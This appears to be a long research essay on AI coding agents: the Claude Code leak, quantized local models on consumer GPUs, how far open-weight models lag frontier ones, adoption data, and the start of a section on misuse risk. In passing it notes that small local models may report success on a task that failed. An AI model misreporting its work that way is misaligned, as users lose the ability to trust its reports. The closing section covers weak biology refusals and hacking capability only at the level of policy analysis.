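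Some of what makes a commercial agent work is in the model or on the company's servers, so a code leak doesn't expose it. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for the Codex harness. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of longer software projects, says that Codex's models are trained to continue from a summary when the context window fills up, and that Claude Code's summaries are made on Anthropic's servers. However, Barbaste and colleagues found a summarising routine in the leaked code, so anyone who obtained that code would have had a working method, though perhaps not the one Anthropic's customers get.

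**Building it without the leak.** The premise that this was impossible is the weakest of the four. OpenAI had already published Codex CLI, a comparable harness, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and was describing it as open source by May 2025. Noles contrasts OpenAI, which opened its harness on purpose, with Anthropic, which did so by accident. OpenCode was already a year old at the time of the leak. Axios notes that outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before then and that Anthropic had sent a takedown notice in response. Engineer's Codex says that much of the prompt text was already readable in the npm package.

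Developers could also copy the important ideas just by using the product. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes an AI system for finding and repairing security flaws, built for a US government competition called AIxCC. The system's developers tried Claude Code and decided that its strengths were good file-editing tools and the use of subagents to keep clutter out of the main agent's context. Months before the leak, they built an agent with both features and called it ClaudeLike.

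The unreleased features are the exception, since nobody could have learned about them by using Claude Code. Rivals learned which ideas Anthropic had thought worth finishing, which may have saved a well-funded competitor some failed experiments. Hobbyists and small firms gained much less, because good free harnesses were already available and knowing another company's plans doesn't help fix bugs.

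**The leaked code dates quickly.** It was version 2.1.88, and by late August Anthropic's *Changelog* had reached 2.1.251, about one version number a day. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of how coding agents behave under security restrictions, could not run Claude Opus 5 even in version 2.1.206 and had to move to 2.1.220. The change needed to support that model may have been small, and it wouldn't matter to someone using a different one. Missing security fixes would matter more. Version 2.1.251 alone fixed several faults that let the agent read or write files outside the folders the user had approved. If those faults were already there in March, copies of the leaked code still have them unless somebody has fixed them separately.

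Barbaste and colleagues compared eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and found that details such as the number of tools went out of date within weeks, while the basic structure held. They also found rivals adopting Claude Code's ideas. For example, the practice of leaving most tool descriptions out of the prompt until the model searches for them spread from one harness to three. Both snapshots were taken after the leak, so the comparison can't show whether the leak sped up this copying. It probably didn't speed up the clearest case, Codex's adoption of Claude Code's names for hooks, the points at which users can attach their own commands. Those names were never secret, because users have to type them into their settings.

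## Small compressed models as agents on consumer hardware

The largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer, but smaller ones fit, usually in compressed form. The computer's memory must also hold the record of the agent's work, which grows throughout a run.

### Quantization and the size of the weights

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Quantization stores them with fewer bits. In a simple version, a program picks a scale for each block of 32 weights, rounds each weight to a whole-number multiple of that scale, and stores the whole number. Four bits allow 16 values and eight bits allow 256. When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored number by its block's scale to approximate the original weight.

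A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 GB.

Real files are larger because they also store the scales. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two formats used by llama.cpp, a free inference program. The 8-bit format stores one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, for a total of 8.5 bits per weight. A common 4-bit format also keeps some weights at 6 bits and averaged 4.88 bits per weight in the file used in the paper. At those rates, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 28.7 GB in the 8-bit format and 16.5 GB in the 4-bit format.

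### The store of past tokens

To avoid reprocessing the whole history for every new token, the inference program keeps two sets of numbers for each past token, called keys and values, at every layer of the model that looks back over the text. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Each token adds

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number,

where the heads are parallel units that each look back over the text separately. A fairly standard model might have 48 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, with 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes 2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 196,608 bytes, or about 0.2 MB. At 100,000 tokens the store takes up about 20 GB, more than the compressed weights.

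This matters much more for agents than for chat. A short conversation is a few thousand tokens long, while Claude Code's fixed text alone may take up 27,000 tokens, and every file it reads and every command output adds more.

Newer attention designs need much less memory. According to Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention, with 4 key-value heads of size 256. The other 48 layers summarize earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory of about 0.15 GB at 32-bit precision. Each additional token therefore takes only a third as much memory as in the standard model.

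| Tokens in the history | Standard model | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (a short chat) | 0.8 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 27,000 (Claude Code's fixed text) | 5.3 GB | 1.8 GB |
| 100,000 (a long agent run) | 19.7 GB | 6.6 GB |
| 262,144 (Qwen's standard limit) | 51.5 GB | 17.2 GB |

A run of 100,000 tokens takes about 25 GB of memory with Qwen's design and 38 GB with the standard one, including 16.5 GB for the weights and about 2 GB for other software, so only the run with Qwen's design fits on the gaming card. Storing the keys and values at 8 bits halves the figures in the table. The more precise 8-bit version of the weights would leave room for only about 18,000 tokens on the same card.

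Mixture-of-experts models help with speed more than memory. Such a model divides much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. All 35 billion must still be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. But the computer reads less than 2 GB of 4-bit weights for each token, compared with 16.5 GB for an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model, and memory reads usually limit speed on home computers. These models therefore suit machines with plenty of fairly slow memory, such as a Mac.

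### Raschka's tests on two desktop machines

For *Using Local Coding Agents*, Raschka ran several mixture-of-experts models of about this size on a Mac Mini and on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Cohere's North Mini Code used up to 30 GB of memory on very long prompts. They produced about 40 tokens a second on the Mac and 30 on the DGX Spark, though Raschka's *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses* gives roughly 40 for both machines. That is about as fast as GPT-5.5 on a paid subscription, and Raschka considers anything above 20 to 30 reasonable for agent work.

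Raschka first tested the models without a harness, on five questions that each required one correct tool call. Qwen got three right, North Mini Code one, and the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B none. One question described an import error, and both Qwen and North Mini Code asked the user for clarification when they should have opened a file. On a related set of five small coding tasks in Qwen Code, where the models could see results and try again, Qwen and North Mini Code each solved four, while Gemma still failed most of them.

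Qwen did better in Codex than in Alibaba's own Qwen Code. In Claude Code, both Qwen and North Mini Code solved all five tasks. Raschka acknowledges that the difference between four and five tasks could easily be chance. The tasks were also too easy to distinguish the better models from each other.

The harnesses differed more clearly in token use, with Claude Code using about twice as many tokens as Codex. Within each harness, the models that could do the tasks used similar amounts. Raschka infers that a harness that uses half the tokens would finish twice as fast, but this is probably too simple. Most of the extra tokens are input, which a computer processes faster than it generates output, and it may be able to reuse earlier processing. The Claude Code run with 578,000 input tokens produced only about 4,500 output tokens, which take less than two minutes to generate at 40 a second. Claude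 Code still felt much slower, however.

Raschka still does most daily work with Codex and Claude Code on closed models, but judges the local ones sufficient for many tasks.

### Qwen3.8-27B on Rails tasks

The developers of Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, ran a larger test. *Agents on Rails* (Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) gave 16 models programming tasks in a Ruby version of mini-SWE-agent. Hidden tests determined whether each run succeeded, and the agents had no access to the wider internet.

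Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card, ranked in the middle of a strong group of models, succeeding in 48 of 63 runs (76%). Claude Opus 5 led with 92%, and Kimi K3, which is far too large for a home computer, scored 90%. Qwen finished between Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 50 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5, which succeeded in 44, but with 63 runs, differences this small may be chance.

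Qwen3.8-27B was also by far the slowest. Its median run took 27 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.6 Terra, which solved one more task and cost 20 cents a run. Dementyev and colleagues had to double the time limit to an hour for Qwen3.8-27B. They don't report running the model on a home computer, and their test system connects to a model provider over the internet, so the 27-minute figure doesn't measure local speed. The model could well take longer on a Mac, where it should run several times slower than the mixture-of-experts models Raschka tested because it uses all its parameters for every token.

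Qwen also scored lowest on using the right built-in Rails feature, at 7.9%, compared with 25.4% for Sonnet 5. This may be because small models have less room to store details about a particular toolkit. Qwen evidently still wrote working code, though someone maintaining that code might prefer the standard features.

### What compression does to tool use

A 4-bit model usually completes about as many agent tasks as the original, but it can make many more mistakes while doing them. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models at 16, 8 and 4 bits as customer-service agents that talked with a simulated customer and used tools to look up and change records. In ten comparisons between 16 and 4 bits, no final score changed significantly.

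In the telecom tasks, some tools belonged to the customer, such as the switch for airplane mode on the customer's phone. In the logs of Gemma-4-31B at 16 bits, 649 tool calls (19.5%) were to tools the agent didn't have. At 4 bits, this rose to 1,646 calls (38.3%), but the final score fell only slightly, from 66.7% to 65.4%.

The score held up because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation, so Gemma could usually recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only the runs that succeeded with at most two failed calls, the 4-bit version was 16.7 points behind. They calculated this from existing runs, and an agent told about the stricter limit might behave differently. But software that acts on a customer's account may well be this strict.

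All but three of the 1,646 bad calls at 4 bits named a tool that the 16-bit version had also called wrongly. This is probably because rounding changes a model's choice only where two options were almost tied. Qwen3.6-27B almost never made this mistake at either 16 bits (0.38% of calls) or 4 bits (0.47%). Users can therefore get some warning by checking how often the 16-bit version makes bad calls, although another Gemma model with the same 16-bit rate got only slightly worse at 4 bits. Eight-bit versions showed almost no damage.

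Most of the mistakes were also easy to fix. After each failed call, a revised harness gave the model the list of valid tools and prompted it to correct the call. This cut wrong calls at 4 bits from 1,646 to 82 and raised the final score to 71.3%.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on programming-contest problems. None of its eight comparisons, two for each of four models, showed a statistically significant loss at 4 bits. But all six comparisons with Qwen models showed a drop of 0.6 to 3.2 points, so a small loss is likely. The models were old and solved less than 14% of the problems, which makes a loss hard to detect. The 7-billion-parameter model also worked differently under one 4-bit method. Its solutions written without testing fell from 17 to none, while those it reached after running its code rose from 10 to 25.

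There is less agreement about whether compression makes an agent worse at recovering when a tool breaks. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models. With one prompt, the 4-bit Llama model scored 17.5 points higher than the 8-bit version when each was scored only on tasks it could do with working tools. When all tasks were counted, it scored 28.3 points lower, because it could do fewer of them even with working tools. The second figure is more relevant to choosing which version to install.

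Compressing a small model below 4 bits per weight can severely reduce its performance as an agent. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three small models on 67 tool-use tasks, most of them with instructions in Polish. Going from 3 bits to 2 cut the best model's success rate from 72% to 4%, and the other two models' rates also collapsed. At 2 bits, the 11-billion-parameter model mostly made up an answer at the first step, while the 7-billion-parameter one kept generating text for thousands of tokens. Larger models may tolerate 2 bits better.

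### Whether small errors add up

In theory, the extra errors from compression should add up over a long run. In the earlier fifty-step example, raising the chance of a lasting error from 1% to 1.5% per step would cut the success rate from 61% to 47%. Final scores fall much less than this in the studies above, so most of the extra errors must not last. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, Gemma recovered after a failed call 55% of the time at both 16 and 4 bits. The gap between the two versions also did not grow steadily as runs went on, and the 4-bit version's rate of wrong calls stayed between 1.3 and 2 times the original's at every stage.

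The extra errors still use energy and time, even when the agent recovers. Abkin and colleagues ran 4-bit and 8-bit versions of two models on 29 coding and data-analysis tasks and measured the electricity they used, including on failed attempts. The 4-bit versions used 6% to 16% less energy per token, but on some tasks they used more energy per completed task, up to 3.5 times as much. In one database query, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token but wrote 59% more tokens, so the finished query took 29% more energy. The extra tokens, which also mean a longer wait on a home computer, came from badly formed tool calls, reruns of tests that had already passed, and wrong answers.

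Qwen3.8-27B uses a fixed-size memory in most of its layers and updates it at every token, so rounding errors can build up there. *STEPQuant* (2026) measured this over about 64,000 tokens. With simple 6-bit rounding of the memory, the model's predictions got worse about 300 times faster than with a method designed to prevent the buildup. A single error mostly faded within a thousand tokens, so the buildup comes from new errors added at every step. Ordinary 4-bit files compress only the weights, so most users will not have this problem.

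### How far a home computer is behind the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* that a single RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on a combined index, about seven months on two sets of exam questions and 12.4 months in a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. The longer lag in the preference ranking, which doesn't use a fixed set of questions, fits this warning.

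Epoch AI's estimate is of little use for judging agents, because it relied mostly on single answers and allowed for only 8,000 tokens of context. It set aside 6.6 GiB of memory for those tokens, based on an older attention design. Qwen3.8-27B can hold over 200,000 tokens in that space at the same 8-bit precision, so context is much less of an obstacle than it was.

Newer figures suggest that the lag is still months, at least on some coding tests. Qwen reports 73.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 78.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier. These are the developer's own scores, so the warning about tuning applies. In the independent Rails results, the model finished two runs behind Claude Opus 4.8, which was still one of the best closed models in summer 2026. Neither comparison shows how a compressed copy would score on consumer hardware.

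Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) covers a more expensive machine, a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the score of the best open-weight model that fits on it rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but doubling a score on an index of tests does not mean doubling intelligence. The top model also fits only because much of it is stored at 2-bit precision. The score of 47 probably comes from the uncompressed version, so the model may perform worse on the laptop.

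Models too large to run on any of these machines are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that they have been about four months behind it since January 2026.

### A research group's use of open models

Meren Lab's *Agentic Coding and AI Synthesis for Life Scientists*, last updated in October 2026, shows how a university-scale group can use these tools. A. Murat Eren, who leads the lab, wrote it for a workshop. It uses only open-source software and open-weight models. Readers install OpenCode and Ollama, try a first model, and then move to a more capable one on their own computer or on a server. An appendix explains how to host a modest model for a whole lab, so that many people share the cost of one good machine.

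The tutorial's main exercise is to add a feature to anvi'o, the lab's own software for analysing microbial data. Readers create test data and work out the right answer before they write the prompt, so they can check what the agent produces. This is sensible with any model, and especially with a small one, which may report success when the task has failed. The tutorial is good evidence that a lab can set up such agents and teach others to use them, but not of how often the agents succeed.

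### What local agents do well and badly

The most direct test of everyday work is *AgBench* (2026), in which Han, Saikumar and two colleagues ran a 6-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B in Pi on 60 tasks. They used one machine with an RTX 5090 and another with an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a processor that shares its memory with the graphics unit, with 96 GB set aside for graphics. For comparison, the same machines ran the tools while the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran in the cloud.

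Running one task at a time, the local agent completed 35 tasks on the RTX 5090 and 31 on the AMD machine, while the cloud agent completed 50 and 47. Repeat runs differed by up to six tasks. The cloud agent's lead of 15 to 16 tasks is well beyond that variation, but the difference between the two machines may be due to chance.

Local agents did well at finding and combining information in documents and spreadsheets (9 of 12 tasks on both machines) and at looking things up online (7 of 10). On the RTX 5090 they also matched the cloud agent at calculations and at setting up software, though these two categories had only ten tasks in total. An adequate local agent may be better than a good remote one for private files. The cloud agent's model received 76% of the sensitive details in the tasks, such as passwords and personal records, while the local agent sent none to a cloud model. The harness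 can still send out other data. Raschka found that Qwen Code, even with a local model, reports usage statistics to Alibaba unless the user turns this off.

One compromise is to have the local agent run the task and query the cloud model when needed. When tasks ran one at a time, this raised the total to 44 on both machines, and the cloud model received only 13% to 22% of the sensitive details.

Local agents did worst at long technical jobs in the terminal, such as building, debugging and recovering software. On the RTX 5090, they completed 4 of 12, compared with 11 for the cloud agent, which accounts for nearly half of the overall gap on that card. The local model's lower token limits may explain part of this difference. It had a context window of 65,536 tokens and could write at most 8,192 at a time, while the cloud model had limits of 1,000,000 and 384,000. In the tests by Li and colleagues,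 Pi ended the run when a reply reached its maximum length, which would hurt a model with a low limit most. On the Rails tasks, where Qwen presumably had higher limits, it did better than DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Local agents are also poorly suited to urgent work. On tasks that every set-up completed, the local agent took an average of 7 minutes on the RTX 5090, while the cloud agent took 2. On the AMD machine, the local agent averaged 15 minutes and the cloud agent 2.

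Running several agents at once gives even worse results, because they share one store of past tokens. When the RTX 5090 ran eight tasks at a time, the local agent completed only 12 of the 60 tasks, and 32 failed because they ran out of context. The AMD machine had enough memory to avoid this, but it was so slow that 20 tasks reached the two-hour limit.

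## How long frontier agent capability takes to reach open models and their users

Frontier agent capability reaches people who rely on open models after three delays. The lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match the closed model's performance. The harness delay is the time until someone runs that model in a harness that lets it perform at that level, and the adoption delay is the time until people start using the resulting agent for real work.

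The three delays can overlap, and any of them can be close to zero. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash in several public harnesses before releasing it, so its users had suitable harnesses from the first day. Most published estimates measure only the lag. Surveys and traffic data show how far adoption has gone, but not how long it took. There seems to be no general estimate of the harness delay, only individual cases.

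### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI's figure of four months comes from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. In an earlier edition, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, the gap averaged three months.

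Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi was therefore at least five months behind on actual scores, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap so much that Kimi may well count as having caught up under the 5% test.

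Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
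| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. Its lag had grown by 29 days, to 93, because no better open model had come out in that time. An average over time, like Epoch AI's, includes such waits, which a release-day lag leaves out. Raschka's rule is also close to Epoch AI's strict test, so it is fairer to compare the 93 days with six months. Open models may have caught up somewhat between May and December, but the two indices use different benchmarks, so we can't tell from these figures.

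Another analysis, from spring 2026, measured the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks. It counted the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did, usually at intervals of five percentage points. The best open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are not published.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag in the length of tasks. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails it half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these data and put open models about 4.4 months behind. By its fit, the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of

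2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74.

Claude Opus 4.6 handles tasks of about 12 hours at this success rate, so an open model from the same time would handle tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla also finds that the task length open models can handle doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because open-model developers have so far mostly followed closed ones, and it suggests that Mozilla's fit, which Mozilla describes as simplified, can't be extrapolated far.

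In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but there have been only three eras, and the six months GLM-5.2 took is well over half of 8.5.

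Most of the other estimates fall in the same range. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimates that Kimi K3 narrowed the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute puts the gap at 4–7 months for hacking tasks. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card were 6–12 months behind when Epoch AI last measured them.

### Why the estimates disagree

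The choice of method can double the measured lag, even for the same two models. o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, and Raschka gives R1's lag as the 130 days between them. The 17-benchmark analysis finds the same lag, 4.3 months, because R1 passed several scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. Cloutier and colleagues averaged a set of reasoning benchmarks and found R1 still 12.1 points behind o1-preview. By their measure, open models closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months.

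Tuning to benchmarks is the most likely reason for the difference between public and private tests. A developer can train on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese open-weight laboratories focus on scores slightly more than closed US laboratories do, because keeping up with the frontier helps them raise money. Clark suspected the same of Kimi K3, though Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Cloutier and colleagues, who have no such stake, prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own composite.

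Some of the difference could come from how the models were tested. To keep their questions secret, people who run private benchmarks often avoid Chinese developers' servers and use other companies that host the models. A faulty set-up at one of these companies can lower an open model's scores without anyone noticing. The private group also included all three reasoning benchmarks, so it is hard to separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject matter.

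The gap also varies with the task and the harness, and a single figure for the lag averages over these differences. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that model developers ran most such tests themselves. In Li and colleagues' tests on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3 in its best harness solved fewer than half as many tasks as the best pairing of a closed model and a harness. Kimi K3 entered in first place in a ranking of website code based on developers' blind votes. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 rating points behind Claude Fable 5, so graders would be expected to prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

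All of these estimates start the clock when a closed model becomes public, but its developer has had it for longer. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues put the wait at 114 days for Anthropic's Fable, assuming that training of the underlying Mythos model ended in mid-February 2026. If Anthropic held back Fable 5.1 for as long, it had a model at Kimi K3.1 Pro's level nearly seven months before 3 December. (Open developers also keep finished models to themselves for a while, so the real distance between the laboratories is probably shorter than that.)

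The capability gap can grow even when the lag stays constant. If the lag stays at Mozilla's 4.4 months, open models can handle tasks of about seven hours when closed models handle 12-hour tasks, a difference of five hours. Once those task lengths double, to 14 and 24 hours, the difference is ten hours. The lag can also look small just after the frontier has jumped. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 was already nine index points ahead of both, about as large a lead as GPT-5.5 had over GPT-5 on Epoch AI's different scale.

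The lag is of little use to a group deciding whether an open model is good enough for a job, because the model's score on similar tasks matters more. The lag is more useful for guessing when the capabilities of today's closed models will be freely available, though it describes only cases where open models have already caught up.

### The harness delay

The harness delay can be very short. Programmers have copied commercial harnesses within days. In the NIST experiments, Claude took about an hour and a half to adapt a harness to a new model, not counting the model's test runs.

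But somebody first has to notice that the model and harness fit poorly. On TUA-Bench, Li and colleagues found that Kimi K3 came close to the best closed pairing of model and harness when run in openJiuwen, but fell far behind it in OpenHands. Someone who tried Kimi K3 only in OpenHands would think open models were much further behind than they are, and might go back to Claude without checking the logs.

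Closed models have had the same problem. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their agent benchmarks but gave users a worse experience. They attributed this to Codex being a cruder harness than Claude Code at the time. A model can therefore score well on benchmarks months before there is a product that people want to use. By late 2026, open harnesses equal commercial ones on ordinary bug repair, so the harness delay is probably short for routine coding. It could still be substantial for long or unusual tasks, and I don't see how to estimate it from the published evidence.

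### How far adoption has gone

The best survey evidence comes from the research firm SlashData, which worked with Mozilla in May 2026 to survey 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to their own applications. The first three rows of the table are from SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, and the last row is the product of the first and third.

| | Open models | Closed models |
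|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Users who have reached a pilot | 60% | 65% |
| Users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |
| All developers who run them in production | 40% | 45% |

The 12-point gap in production use is measured among the users of each type of model. Open models have more users, so the gap among all developers surveyed is only four or five points. Free downloads probably attract more people who are just experimenting, which would lower the production rate for open models even if they were as easy to deploy.

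When Mozilla asked about obstacles, developers most often named infrastructure or computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deployment and hosting (23%). Only 17% said the model's performance was not good enough. SlashData reports that the production rate for closed models rises from 54% in small businesses to 73% in large enterprises, while the rate for open models stays between 53% and 57%. It argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large enterprises would do better with open models too, so the obstacle must be a lack of tooling, including harnesses.

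That is plausible but not the only explanation. Large companies may prefer a supplier that takes responsibility for the service, and Mozilla's report notes that closed services come with security certification and health-privacy compliance as standard. The list of obstacles did not include harnesses, so SlashData's conclusion about them is an inference. In a statement at the report's launch, Mozilla went further and said that changing the surrounding software can affect performance more than changing the model. That can happen with weak models or long tasks, but in Liu and Han's tests on hard software bugs, changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness.

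Traffic data suggest much faster adoption. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the tokens it routes rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, which implies that their tokens cost about ten times as much on average. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell by 23.2% in August on Vercel's AI Gateway, where open models also carry most of the traffic.

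Tokens are a poor measure of how many people use a model. OpenRouter classifies its customers' access keys by behaviour, and in November the keys that behaved like agents accounted for 79% of tokens but 21% of requests. In October their average request contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a key that behaved like a person. Agent requests are larger because a harness resends the history at every step. A few busy agents on a cheap model can therefore use more tokens than thousands of people asking Claude questions.

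OpenRouter's customers are also more likely than most people to try an open model, because people choose a router to switch between models, often to save money. The data normally leave out people who pay Anthropic for a Claude Code subscription and people who run Qwen at home. OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market". It processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion a day, or at least 280 trillion a week, for customers' customized models alone, according to Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). Lambert calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and points out that the large cloud companies, which probably host much of this use, don't seem to publish separate figures for it.

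Developers who already use a router can adopt a new model within days. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December show Amazon's Ergo handling 2.5 trillion tokens within about a week of its release, roughly 1% of the service's traffic. But the most capable open model is not the most used. In the same week, Kimi K3.1 Pro handled 5 trillion tokens and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 78 trillion. Most of the growth in open models comes from cheap ones, so it is weak evidence of how quickly people adopt near-frontier capability.

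The chief executive of Cline, which makes an open-source coding harness, also reported growth. He said at an industry event that Cline's token use had grown 20-fold in four months, with a turning point in May, when several strong open-weight models came out (Faye, 2026, *AI coding harness openness drives Cline's open-weight growth*). This is the vendor's own figure, and it could reflect the same users running much longer tasks rather than more users. The timing of the growth is more informative than its size. If use of an existing harness took off when better models arrived, then the earlier models had been limiting Cline's users.

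### Wider access and higher performance

When a useful harness becomes public, it helps people with weak models and people with strong ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separated two effects of this kind for the cost of training. They write a model's performance as

*p* = *f*(*i*),

where *i* is the money spent on computing power and *f* improves over time as chips and algorithms get better. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more groups can reach it. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to a certain accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first, even as the old ones spread.

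A published harness works in much the same way, except that what users can achieve depends on the quality of their model rather than the size of their budget. In the earlier fifty-step example, the harness raised the middle model's success rate from 8% to 61%, the same rate the strongest model had reached without it. This is the access effect. But the owner of the strongest model can download the same harness and reach 90%, which is the performance effect.

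The leader's margin over another model grows only if the leader gains more points. In that example, the gap between the middle and the strongest model shrinks from 53 points to about 30. The gap between the weakest and the strongest grows from 61 points to more than 85, because the weakest model gains only five. Fan and colleagues saw both outcomes on SWE-bench Verified. With a short context window, context management helped their largest model far more than their smallest, so the gap widened. Planning raised only the smallest model's score. The large model's owner could leave planning off, so publishing the planning method narrows the gap without making the leader worse.

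Pilz and colleagues add two conditions that apply well to agents. First, performance can reach a ceiling. The best models already solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, so followers catch up on that kind of work whatever the leader does. Second, access to improvements can be unequal. Their argument that leaders and followers benefit together assumes that both can use each advance, but leaders keep some advances to themselves. Claude Code and Codex give Anthropic and OpenAI data on real tasks and users' reactions, which a published harness doesn't include. Interconnects expects training on that kind of data to be the first technical area where closed laboratories can clearly pull ahead.

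## Whether free harnesses and open weights make serious misuse easier

People who want to break into computers can download the same models and harnesses as everyone else, and after about the same delay. The argument that this makes serious misuse easier has four premises:

1. Agents built from open-weight models are capable enough to cause serious harm.
2. Individuals and small groups can afford to run them and know how to.
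3. These people could not get equally good help elsewhere.
4. Defenders do not gain as much from the same tools.

If the first three premises are true, serious misuse becomes easier for somebody. Whether total harm rises depends on the fourth, since an agent that finds flaws for a thief also finds them for the company that can repair them. The third premise may not be equally true of harnesses and weights, because a criminal has many substitutes for any one harness.

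Nearly all the public evidence concerns hacking, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within NIST, has also looked at biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this open-weight model answered more sensitive biological questions than US models did. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence that the model's refusals are weak, but little evidence of whether it could help someone cause an outbreak.

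### Short tasks and long attacks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of open and closed models on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. This held at all four difficulty levels, from tasks for a data analyst with little security training to tasks for specialists with ten years' experience. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

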